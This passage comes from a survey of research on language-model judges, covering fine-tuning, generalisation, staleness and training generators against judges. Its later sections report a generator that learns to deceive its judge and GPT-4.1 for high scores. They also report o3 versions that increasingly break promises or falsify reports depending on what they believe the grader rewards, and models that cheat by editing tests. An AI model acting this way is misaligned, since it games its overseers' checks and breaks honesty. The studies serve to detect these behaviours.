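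### Whether such a judge is only a classifier

Huang and colleagues argue that these failures occur because fine-tuning on one task, with one fixed prompt, turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. A classifier assigns each input one of a few labels, as a spam filter does, and does not follow instructions.

To test this, they trained three new judges on each of the four training sets. The first was Vicuna-7B, which wrote its verdict as text, like an ordinary judge. The second was the same model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that cannot write text. On JudgeLM's test, the three judges scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, and their verdicts resembled one another's much more than they resembled GPT-4's. DeBERTa fell well behind only on Auto-J's test, possibly because it can read no more than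 512 tokens and many of those items are longer.

These results show that a model that can't write a sentence or follow an instruction can still do well on such tests. They are weaker evidence about how the larger judges work, because models trained on the same labels tend to agree. The resemblance was also weaker outside the training data. DeBERTa scored higher than all four published judges on each of LLMBar's misleading sets, though still below 50% on three of them.

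A more direct test is to alter the clue that a judge may be relying on, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) did using 311 logs of an agent playing text games. The makers of the benchmark had injected one error into each log, and the judge had to name the faulty step. In all but one log, the injection also made the agent's written reasoning stop at that step. A program that always picks the last step with any reasoning, whatever the reasoning says, is therefore right 99.7% of the time.

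Judges fine-tuned on these logs scored at least 99.7%, while a prompted GPT-4.1 scored 58.8%. Xu and Gao then had another model fill the empty steps after the error with plausible reasoning. The error did not move, so a judge that was actually detecting it should have given the same answer as before.

| Judge | Points lost when reasoning continues after the error |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 1.5B parameters (two runs) | 98 and 99 |
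| Fine-tuned, 8B parameters (two runs) | 36 and 31 |
| The same 8B model before fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 9 |

This supports Huang and colleagues' diagnosis better than their own comparison does. Fine-tuning taught the judges to depend on whatever predicted the label, which here was an accident of how the data was made. Few datasets contain a clue that predicts the label 99.7% of the time, but a weaker clue such as length could mislead a judge in the same way.

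### Sending the doubtful half to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues didn't conclude that developers should abandon fine-tuned judges. Their remedy, CascadedEval, lets the small judge evaluate everything and then sends the half of the cases on which it is least confident to GPT-4. They measure confidence with entropy, the measure of a model's uncertainty about the next word:

$$H_{\text{judge}} - H_{\text{base}}$$

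Here $H_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average entropy over the words of its evaluation, and $H_{\text{base}}$ is the same average for the model before fine-tuning. A low value means fine-tuning made the model much more certain, which suggests the case resembles the training data.

Over four test sets, JudgeLM alone averaged 69.7%, GPT-4 alone 78.9%, and the cascade, which sent half the cases to GPT-4, 77.5%. Sending a random half would be expected to give 74.3%, the midpoint of the first two averages, so about 4.6 points of the cascade's gain over JudgeLM came from GPT-4's greater accuracy and 3.2 from choosing the right cases. The same calculation for Auto-J also gives 3.2 points from choosing cases. Subtracting the base model's entropy from the judge's added little, since the judge's entropy alone identified reliable verdicts about as well.

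The saving matters less than it did in 2024. At the earlier estimate of a third of a cent per GPT-5.4 score, letting the small judge decide half of 100,000 cases saves about $170, minus the cost of running it. Giving it a fixed half is also risky on an entirely new task, because it decides the 50% of cases where it is most confident even if its confidence is low on all of them. On the safety benchmark, where Auto-J had little relevant training, its cascade scored 93.9%, compared with 98.8% for GPT-4 alone. A fixed confidence threshold, below which every case goes to the stronger model, would adapt better.

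*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses a separate model to predict which of several judges will be reliable on each case. When the researchers left out one data source at a time, the method beat single judges and fixed panels on all three sources for one task, but it did less well on SummEval, a set of summaries.

### FLAMe: reusing five million human judgments

If training on one narrow task makes a judge a narrow classifier, training on many tasks should help. Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Autoraters*, built Google's judge FLAMe on this idea. They collected 5.3 million human judgments that other researchers had published, covering 102 tasks from rating translations to choosing between a correct program and a buggy one. They left out judgments written by models because those can contain errors and model providers restrict their use.

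Most of the work was making the datasets compatible. Each had its own file format and rating scale, and many were poorly documented. The team read the original papers, asked their authors about anything unclear, and wrote instructions for each task based on what the original annotators had been told. This took three to four hours per dataset. Even if every task had come from a separate dataset, the total would be 300 to 400 hours, compared with roughly 6,100 hours estimated earlier for CriticGPT's planted bugs.

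Every training example then had the same three parts: instructions, the material to judge, and the expected evaluation. In one example, the task is to judge whether an article supports everything in a summary. The article reports that a council will sell a Henry Moore sculpture of a seated woman, and the summary describes her as sitting on a concrete plinth. The expected answer is "No" because the article doesn't mention a plinth. Another example might require a score from 1 to 5 or a choice between two poems, so the model has to rely on the instructions to determine the task.

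FLAMe started from PaLM-2-24B, a model with 24 billion parameters. On 11 benchmarks whose tasks were not in the training data, it scored higher than PaLM-2-24B on nine, the same on one and slightly lower on one. It beat GPT-4 on six of the 11. Some of these differences are too small to mean much, because most tasks were tested on at most 256 examples, which gives a standard error of about three points. Some tasks were also less new than others. For one benchmark of summaries, the training data included comparisons from the same dataset, and only the ratings of individual summaries were new.

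The transfer was also uneven across tasks. Vu and colleagues found that a FLAMe version's score on RewardBench was only weakly related to its scores on the other new tasks, so a good result on one unfamiliar benchmark is a poor predictor of results on another. They also trained FLAMe for 50 more steps on four sets of comparisons, which raised its RewardBench score from 86.0% to 87.8% but lowered its accuracy at choosing between continuations of a text from 69.9% to 57.5%. The test of continuations was small, but a drop of 12 points suggests that even brief specialised training can make a judge worse at other tasks.

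### FARE: more formats and newer answers

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at Salesforce with stronger base models and an emphasis on reasoning. Their FARE judges learned from 2.5 million examples covering five tasks: comparing two answers, finding errors in individual steps, checking an answer against a reference, checking an answer without one, and scoring an answer.

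About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets labeled by people or strong models, and programs made the rest. Some programs added an error, such as an extra argument, to a correct instruction to a software tool. For questions with known answers, 12 models from six families each wrote up to 20 answers, which were labeled right or wrong using the answer key.

As in the later rounds of *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the judge's main training used its own evaluations that had reached the correct verdict, rather than a teacher's. The table compares both projects with the models they started from. The last column shows GPT-4 for FLAMe and GPT-5 for FARE. For answers to hard questions and for tool use, a judgment counts as correct only if the judge makes the right choice with the two responses in either order.

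| Judge | What the benchmark tests | Before training | After training | GPT-4 or GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMe | General comparisons (RewardBench) | 62.9 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| FLAMe | Whether a document supports a claim | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.6 |
| FLAMe | Literary translations | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| FLAMe | Poems | 54.2 | 53.6 | 56.9 |
| FARE, 20B | Right and wrong answers to hard questions (JudgeBench) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
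| FARE, 20B | Subtle differences in content (RM-Bench) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| FARE, 20B | Errors in steps of maths solutions | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| FARE, 20B | Tool use | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |

FLAMe's largest gains came where PaLM-2-24B had been weak. FARE started from gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model that was already a fairly good judge, and gained seven points or less on most benchmarks. The exceptions were tool use and errors in single steps, which its training data covered directly. FARE's training data included the formats of these benchmarks, though not the benchmarks themselves. Its results are therefore good evidence that a judge can learn many formats at once, but weaker evidence that it can handle a format absent from its training data.

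A small amount of targeted data still helped after this training. Xu and colleagues tested FARE on judging test cases for programs, where it beat gpt-oss-20B by 11.7 points. Training it on 15,000 more pairs of programs, 0.6% as much data as the original collection, added another 10.5 points.

### Which kind of breadth helps

Training a judge on more datasets isn't enough to make it handle new formats. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Wu, Kan and colleagues trained image judges at Meta on six datasets covering safety, visual quality and how well an image matches its description. Every example showed one image and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers then tested the judges on choosing the safer of two images, which requires the same knowledge in a new format.

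| Judge | Safety of one image | Safer of two images |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on all six datasets | 89.5 | 49.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on all six datasets | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The figures are F1 scores averaged over the two possible labels. Supervised fine-tuning produced the better judge of single images, but it destroyed the model's ability to compare them. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct verdict and a smaller one for the required format, improved both abilities. Wu and colleagues think that reasoning before the verdict taught the judge what makes an image unsafe, whereas supervised fine-tuning taught it to associate answers with particular pictures. Their comparison can't separate the effects of the reasoning and the reward. On matching pictures to descriptions, reinforcement learning raised the score for pairs only about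 one point above the untrained model's.

A developer who knows which formats a judge will handle can include them all in the training data, as FLAMe and FARE did. If the formats may change later, reinforcement learning looks safer, at least for judges of images.

General models have also improved, so a trained judge's performance across tasks has to be compared with theirs. In August 2026, Qian and colleagues found that specialised judges, including some with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general models across four benchmarks. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested Prometheus 2 and likewise found most specialised models too limited for general use. Fine-tuning still seems to make verdicts more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), one measure of inconsistency was 0.53 for a small Qwen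 model and 0.25 for a judge trained from it.

### The shelf life of a judge

None of these tests measures the effect of changing only the generator. Singh and colleagues designed an experiment to measure it. They treated the judge's input as two parts, the question and the answers to it, either of which can differ from the training data while the other stays the same.

The experiment used two collections of questions with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. Nine models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR, the models fell into two groups. The weak ones, which were mostly older, were right 17 to 26% of the time, and the strong ones 42 to 50%. Each training pair consisted of a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so the judge couldn't succeed by favoring one model's style.

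The team trained one set of judges on weak models' answers and another on strong models' answers to the same questions. They trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a combination of the two. GPT-4o supplied the explanations. The scores are consistent accuracy, which counts a judgment as correct only if the judge gives the right verdict with the two answers in either order.

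Their main measure shows how a judge trained on weak answers copes with strong ones:

$$\text{FutureProof} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$J_{\text{weak}}$ is the judge trained on weak answers, and the subscript of Acc gives the answers it is judging. With DPO, Mistral-24B scored 68.56% on weak answers and 65.36% on strong ones, so its FutureProof value is −3.2 points. Another measure shows what a developer gains by training on strong answers instead:

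$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

The Mistral-24B judge trained on strong answers scored 69.73% on them, so refreshing added 4.4 points (69.73 − 65.36). The paper's text gives 7.6 for this case, but in its list of accuracies that gain belongs to Ministral-8B with the combined recipe. The table gives the results on new DeepScaleR questions, in percentage points. The "Untrained" column shows how much lower each base model scored on strong answers than on weak ones before training.

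| Measure | Base model | Untrained | Supervised | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Llama-3.1-8B | −3.0 | −4.2 | −5.5 | −3.2 |
| FutureProof | Ministral-8B | −4.7 | −4.0 | −1.6 | −3.5 |
| FutureProof | Mistral-24B | −2.7 | −0.9 | −3.2 | −6.2 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Ministral-8B | – | 2.0 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Mistral-24B | – | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 |

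Every FutureProof value is negative, and Singh and colleagues conclude that judges struggle with newer models. But untrained models also did worse on strong models' answers, by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. Most of the drop could therefore be because strong models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot, whatever it was trained on.

RefreshAdvantage is better evidence that judges go out of date, because it compares two judges on the same answers. It is positive in all nine cases and averages about four points. In eight of the nine cases, the judge trained on strong answers also did better on strong answers than on weak ones, so the strong answers were not too hard for a judge trained on them.

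An outdated judge was still much better than an untrained one. On strong models' answers, Mistral-24B scored 38.0% before training, 65.4% after training on weak models' answers and 69.7% after training on strong models' answers. The older data was therefore enough for 27 of the 32 points gained with the newer data. The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, with FutureProof values between −0.1 and −1.8 and gains from refreshing of 1.3 to 4.4. Refreshed judges could also replace the old ones on weak models' answers. On DeepScaleR, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

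The better of these generators was only about twice as accurate as the other on the same problems. A judge trained in 2024 and used in late 2026 would have to grade models that have changed much more, and the experiment can't show whether its performance would fall in proportion.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a judge's probabilities to match the true accuracy of answers by four models, then kept the adjustment fixed. The probabilities still tracked accuracy on 25,600 answers per run from a fifth model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose answers changed as it trained. However, Qwen3-1.7B is small, so the result is weak evidence of how well the judge would work on a much stronger model.

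### New questions cost more than new generators

Singh and colleagues also tested the judge on new answers to questions from the training set and on answers to questions it had never seen. Mistral-24B, trained with DPO on strong answers, scored 79.1% on the familiar questions and 69.7% on the new ones. This 9.4-point drop is more than twice what the same model gained from refreshing. The untrained model scored about the same on both sets, so the drop was not because the new questions were harder.

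The likely reason is that the judge remembered the training questions. Training went through the data three times, and each pair came with an explanation of which answer was right. When a question returned with fresh answers, the judge may have recognised the correct result without checking the working. Supervised fine-tuning produced less accurate judges but usually led to smaller drops, and the largest model had the largest drop with most recipes. A developer with a fixed set of test questions can exploit this by training the judge on them, but the judge's score on those questions will then overstate how well it handles anything else.

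The drop was measured on new olympiad problems from the same collections as the training questions. The judge could do even worse on new subjects.

### Updating an old judge

Training a new judge from scratch for every generation of models takes a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues therefore took the judges already trained with DPO on weak answers and trained them for one more pass over the strong answers, which took about 1,000 steps instead of 2,800. The table gives their accuracy on strong answers to new DeepScaleR questions.

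| Base model | Old judge | Updated judge | New judge trained on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

According to the paper, updating nearly removes the advantage of a new judge for two of the models, but these accuracies leave advantages of 3.7 to 4.3 points. FutureProof did improve, rising from −3.2 to −0.8 for Mistral-24B, but most of that gain came from a fall in the judge's accuracy on weak answers, from 68.6% to 66.8%. Developers should look at both scores, because the gap between them can shrink when one gets worse.

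The update was also sensitive to its settings. With a lower value of $\beta$, the constant in DPO that controls how far the model can move from its earlier copy, Mistral-24B's score fell to 62.4%, below that of the judge the update was meant to improve. This evidence suggests that developers should train a new judge if they can afford to.

For mathematics, an answer key can supply the fresh labels, but for customer service replies people would have to judge the new answers.

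### Adapting to a new set of annotators

A new group of annotators can change which replies count as rude or too personal, whereas the right answer to a maths problem stays the same even when a stronger model generates the answers. A judge can't learn the new annotators' views from older data, however much there is, but it may not need much retraining to learn them.

Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues tried this with soft prompt tuning in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (November 2026). A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. Soft prompt tuning puts extra lists, which don't correspond to any word, in front of the input and trains only those. The team used 32 extra lists. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, so training adjusted 131,072 numbers and left the model's own eight billion unchanged.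 Removing the extra lists restores the original model, so the judge can't lose its general abilities the way a fully fine-tuned judge can.

The data came from FairBotBench, a collection of conversations between shoppers and chatbots. Three annotators rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Janusko and colleagues trained a separate soft prompt for each quality on 9,615 replies and tested it on 1,941 others. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

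Soft prompts improved agreement for all four base models on all three qualities. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, went from −0.76 to 0.75 on bias. Such a large change suggests that the untrained model was misusing the scale, and it did give nearly every reply a 1 or a 2. Llama 3.1 8B partly inverted the toxicity scale. Its alpha was −0.54, and reversing its scores alone would have raised this to 0.39.

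Better instructions fixed much of this without training. When Llama 3.1 8B received the longer guidelines written for the human annotators, its alpha for toxicity rose to 0.64, compared with about 0.75 for the soft prompt. A developer should therefore try the annotators' guidelines before collecting thousands of ratings for training.

The best tuned judge, Qwen 3.5 9B, agreed with the annotators more than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on every quality. However, the GPT models were given only the short rubric, without the full guidelines or examples of the ratings. The comparison shows that knowing these annotators' habits helps, and a GPT model with the same information might do as well. The tuned scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers tried two ways of starting the training and reported the one that did better on the test data.

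Some of the learning carried over to other data. The toxicity prompts improved all four models on ToxiGen, a set of 940 short texts with toxicity ratings and no connection to shopping. Qwen 3.5 9B reached an alpha of 0.62 and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.41. Part of the improvement may come from learning which end of the scale means "toxic", which would help on any dataset that uses the same scale.

The method needs little computing and storage, but it depends on a lot of human work. Three ratings for each of 9,615 replies make 28,845 readings. At a guess of 30 seconds to read a reply and score all three qualities, that is about 240 hours. Janusko and colleagues did not test how few ratings would have been enough. When a developer moves to a new base model, the old ratings can train a new soft prompt, but if the annotators' standards change, people have to rate replies again.

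## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a judge

A judge that matches people's verdicts on a fixed test can still be a poor source of rewards, because the test answers came from models that weren't trained against that judge. During training against the judge, a generator produces many answers, and the high-scoring ones become more likely, including any that the judge overrates.

Suppose a judge is right about 99% of answers but scores the other 1%, which are bad, above every good answer. This judge would do well on a test, but if a developer samples 100 answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping a bad one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. With 300 answers, it is 95%. Reinforcement learning selects answers in a similar way at every step and trains the generator to produce more like the high-scoring ones, so a kind of answer that was rare at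 the start can become the usual one.

### Quality rises, then falls

Developers had often seen this effect, but measuring it is expensive because people have to rate the generator's answers at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. This model chose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised a generator against each smaller model and used the gold model to score its answers.

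The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the later stage, when the reward model's score rises while the true score falls.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the generator had moved from its starting point with $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is zero when the old and new generators give every output the same probability, and grows as they differ. For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows

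$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The formula returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, so a generator that moves about 2.7 times as far as it should ends up no better than before training. A developer who watches only the small model's score sees steady progress throughout.

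Random errors in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the quality, an answer that scores five points above average is about four points above average in true quality. Selecting for high scores therefore still improves quality, though by less than the scores rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the generator will keep lengthening its answers long after this stops helping.

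Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true score. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### Judges that reason and judges that only score

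Liu, Yu and colleagues used the same design to test language model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its judgments to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models.

The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning and score. They were then trained with GRPO, using a reward that fell as their score moved further from the gold-standard one. The researchers then used each judge to train generators with four to eight billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. The gold-standard judge scored the generators' answers to 1,000 new requests.

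The table shows how well each judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test (Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100) and what happened to the generators.

| Judge used in training | Agreement on the fixed test | Generators' scores from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Kept rising, to very high |
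| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Kept rising, to very high |
| Reasoning, 4B, without imitation | 85.1 | Similar to non-reasoning judges |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitation | 86.0 | Similar to non-reasoning judges |

Nearly every generator ended with a near-maximum score from the judge that trained it. The fixed test poorly predicted which judges would fail. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored higher on it than the smaller reasoning judge, and the two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored less than a point apart, although only one of them led to high gold-standard scores.

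When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the best-scoring generator, they found that it had earned its high scores by deceiving the judge rather than by answering well, consistently across the more than 100 examples they inspected. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which played no part in the training and is the judge for the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. The generator scored 89.6% there, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.4% for a much larger model from the generator's own Llama 3.1 family. On the benchmark's harder technical requests, the generator scored only 39.1%, but a version trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2%, level with o3. The generators built on the two Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark.

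The gold-standard scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so a shorter experiment could have missed the deception. Gao and colleagues had warned that their formulas might fail once generators could manipulate a reward model, but they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do so. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an eight-billion-parameter generator manipulated a judge 15 times its size.

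Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective at raising the gold-standard score, and that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning is essential for this. But the score may have risen because a judge that copied the gold-standard judge's reasoning also copied its weaknesses, so outputs that fool the small judge also fool the large one. A non-reasoning judge would have more weaknesses of its own, and the gold-standard judge would give low scores to outputs that exploit them. If so, generators learned to exploit errors in both kinds of judge, and the experiment could detect only the errors that the gold-standard judge did not share.

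### Remedies that delay the fall

Larger judges help for a while. Gao and colleagues found that the peak gold score rose smoothly with the size of the reward model. Liu and colleagues found that larger non-reasoning judges raised the peak and delayed the decline after it, but every generator trained against a non-reasoning judge still scored poorly by the end of training. More training data for the reward model also improved the gold score, but four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one.

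The usual safeguard in RLHF, a penalty for moving too far from the original generator, did little in either experiment. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warned that this result might depend on other settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the gold-standard score fell each time.

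Rubrics written by the gold-standard judge made the judges more accurate, but the generators trained against them failed in the same way. The rubrics raised the agreement of an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9, and that of a trained one by two points. Longer reasoning had a clearer effect. Judges that reasoned for an average of 43 tokens led to worse over-optimisation than those that used 200, and the best gold-standard scores came with judges that used 982. But the deceptive generators were trained with judges that reasoned for this long, so the higher scores are poor evidence that longer reasoning solves the problem.

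Warning the judge, gpt-oss-120b, did not work either. Its prompt already told it to give very low marks to answers designed to win a high score. After finding the deception, the team rewrote the prompt several times to target it, but the judge still missed it.

Replacing the judge during training is more promising, at least on paper. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if developers trained a new reward model on fresh feedback at regular intervals. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, $k$ rounds raise the final gold score by

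$$\beta\, d \log k$$

With a single reward model, the gold score has a peak value of $\beta d$. Four rounds would add $1.39\,\beta d$ at the same distance, more than doubling the score. They did not test this, and the calculation can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. It also assumes the fresh labels are right, so new judgments from a deceived judge would not help.

A developer can use a separate judge to decide when to stop training, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the training judge. OpenAI keeps its deployed code reviewer separate from its training checks, which makes this independence easier to maintain. Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or training judges on deceptive answers, but they tested neither. People exposed the deception in their experiment by reading about a hundred outputs, which costs very little compared with the training. A full run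 took about 120 hours on four eight-GPU machines, plus four more machines for the judge. If all eight machines are alike, that costs roughly $15,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

### Better verdicts do not always train better generators

A judge's accuracy doesn't fully predict how useful it is for training, even when the generator's outputs aren't deceptive. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in September 2026 in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, using medical and scientific questions that each had their own rubric. They trained two generators, each with under two billion parameters, using GRPO and judges of 3 and 20 billion parameters. Three stronger models provided the labels used to measure the judges' accuracy, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained generators.

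By default, the judge considered each criterion separately, writing a critique before deciding whether the answer met it. The researchers changed one part of this procedure at a time.

| Change | Effect on the judge's accuracy | Generator did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, 3B judge | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 comparisons |
| Scores from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, 20B judge | Lower in 4 of 4 settings | 7 of 8 comparisons |
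| All criteria in one call, both judges | Lower in 7 of 8 settings | 6 of 16 comparisons |

In the first two rows, accuracy and training results moved in opposite directions, but the differences are modest. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, switching to scores improved the generators by about one point out of 100 on average. Accuracy is also measured slightly differently for scores, because a judge that gives 7 where the label is 8 gets most of the credit.

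Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of scores to fewer ties between answers. They measured the share of groups in which all eight answers to a question received the same reward, because GRPO gives the generator no training signal from such groups. They also measured the share of tied pairs within each group. If six answers get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, 15 of the 28 pairs (54%) are tied, but the generator can still learn from the group. Scores reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of groups with equal rewards in seven.

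Their figures only partly support this explanation. When the 3-billion-parameter judge marked all criteria on science questions in one call, uniform groups rose from 4.7% to 25.3% for one generator and from 2.6% to 33.8% for the other, and test scores fell in three of four comparisons. But when the larger judge gave verdicts without critiques on medical questions, uniform groups rose from 6.2% to 38.8% for one generator, and that generator's test scores stayed almost the same. These rates cover only the first 80 steps of a single run, so the gap may have narrowed later. Still, a high rate of uniform groups is a good reason to inspect the rewards, though it doesn't prove that training will fail.

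Giving the verdict before the critique led to the best or joint best generator in 12 of 16 settings, which goes against the usual advice for prompted judges. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a wrong critique and then give a verdict that matches it.

A developer can also use the judge without training the generator. Zhang and colleagues had judges pick the best of several answers, and the average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40. Because the generator doesn't change, an error in the judge affects only the answers it picks. Over-optimisation can still occur, as Gao and colleagues showed with up to 60,000 answers per question. Some of the gain Zhang and colleagues measured may also not be real, since one of their two judges comes from the same family of models as the final grader.

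### Models that learn to side with the grader

The generators above could have found high-scoring outputs by trial and error. A more capable model can also work out what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, is likely to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that tries to score well with the grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

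The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show a model acting on it. Any difference in how the two copies behave shows whose wishes the model follows.

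They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
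| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader would reward. It had not simply made the model less honest, since the late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model can falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

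The same trend appeared on average across 14 tests of harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The late version followed the grader's preference more often than the early one did, whether the conflicting preference came from the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The model's choices between two parties other than the grader changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main coding tests and uncertain on the others.

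Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run of o3, mostly on short programming tasks. The method took many attempts to get working, so a negative result on another model might only mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Later versions of o3 could also have absorbed the documents better, though the researchers checked several explanations of this kind and none accounted for the change.

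The result applies to any automatic grader, including the unit tests and answer keys in earlier sections. A more accurate grader removes some opportunities to score well by doing the wrong thing, but it can't distinguish a model that pursues the right result from one that pursues the reward, because both get full marks. A model that mainly pursues the reward could therefore pass a judge's safety tests and behave differently where it predicts that nobody is grading.

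### Critiques as training material

A model can also learn from the text of a critique instead of from rewards based on it. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (October 2026) with agents that serve airline and retail customers or shop in a simulated online store.

The student agent attempts each training task 16 times. A teacher model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviews every action and writes a critique and a corrected action for each wrong one. The teacher can see information that the student can't, such as the correct actions and the criteria for success. Suppose the student cancels a booking before checking that the fare allows it. The training example keeps the cancellation and adds a message that the last action was wrong. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the student to write the critique, followed by the right action, which is to look up the fare rules. After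 training, nobody criticises the agent or asks it to criticise itself.

The table gives success rates. "Corrected action" means training on the right action with the mistake removed from the record.

| Student | Task | Untrained | Corrected action | Critique only | Critique and corrected action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Customer service | 24.5% | 35.9% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Customer service | 42.4% | 49.7% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
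| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Customer service | 47.8% | 52.1% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Customer service | 65.1% | 66.7% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Online store | 43.1% | 54.6% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Online store | 42.1% | 59.2% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Online store | 24.3% | 31.6% | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Online store | 53.1% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 61.0% |

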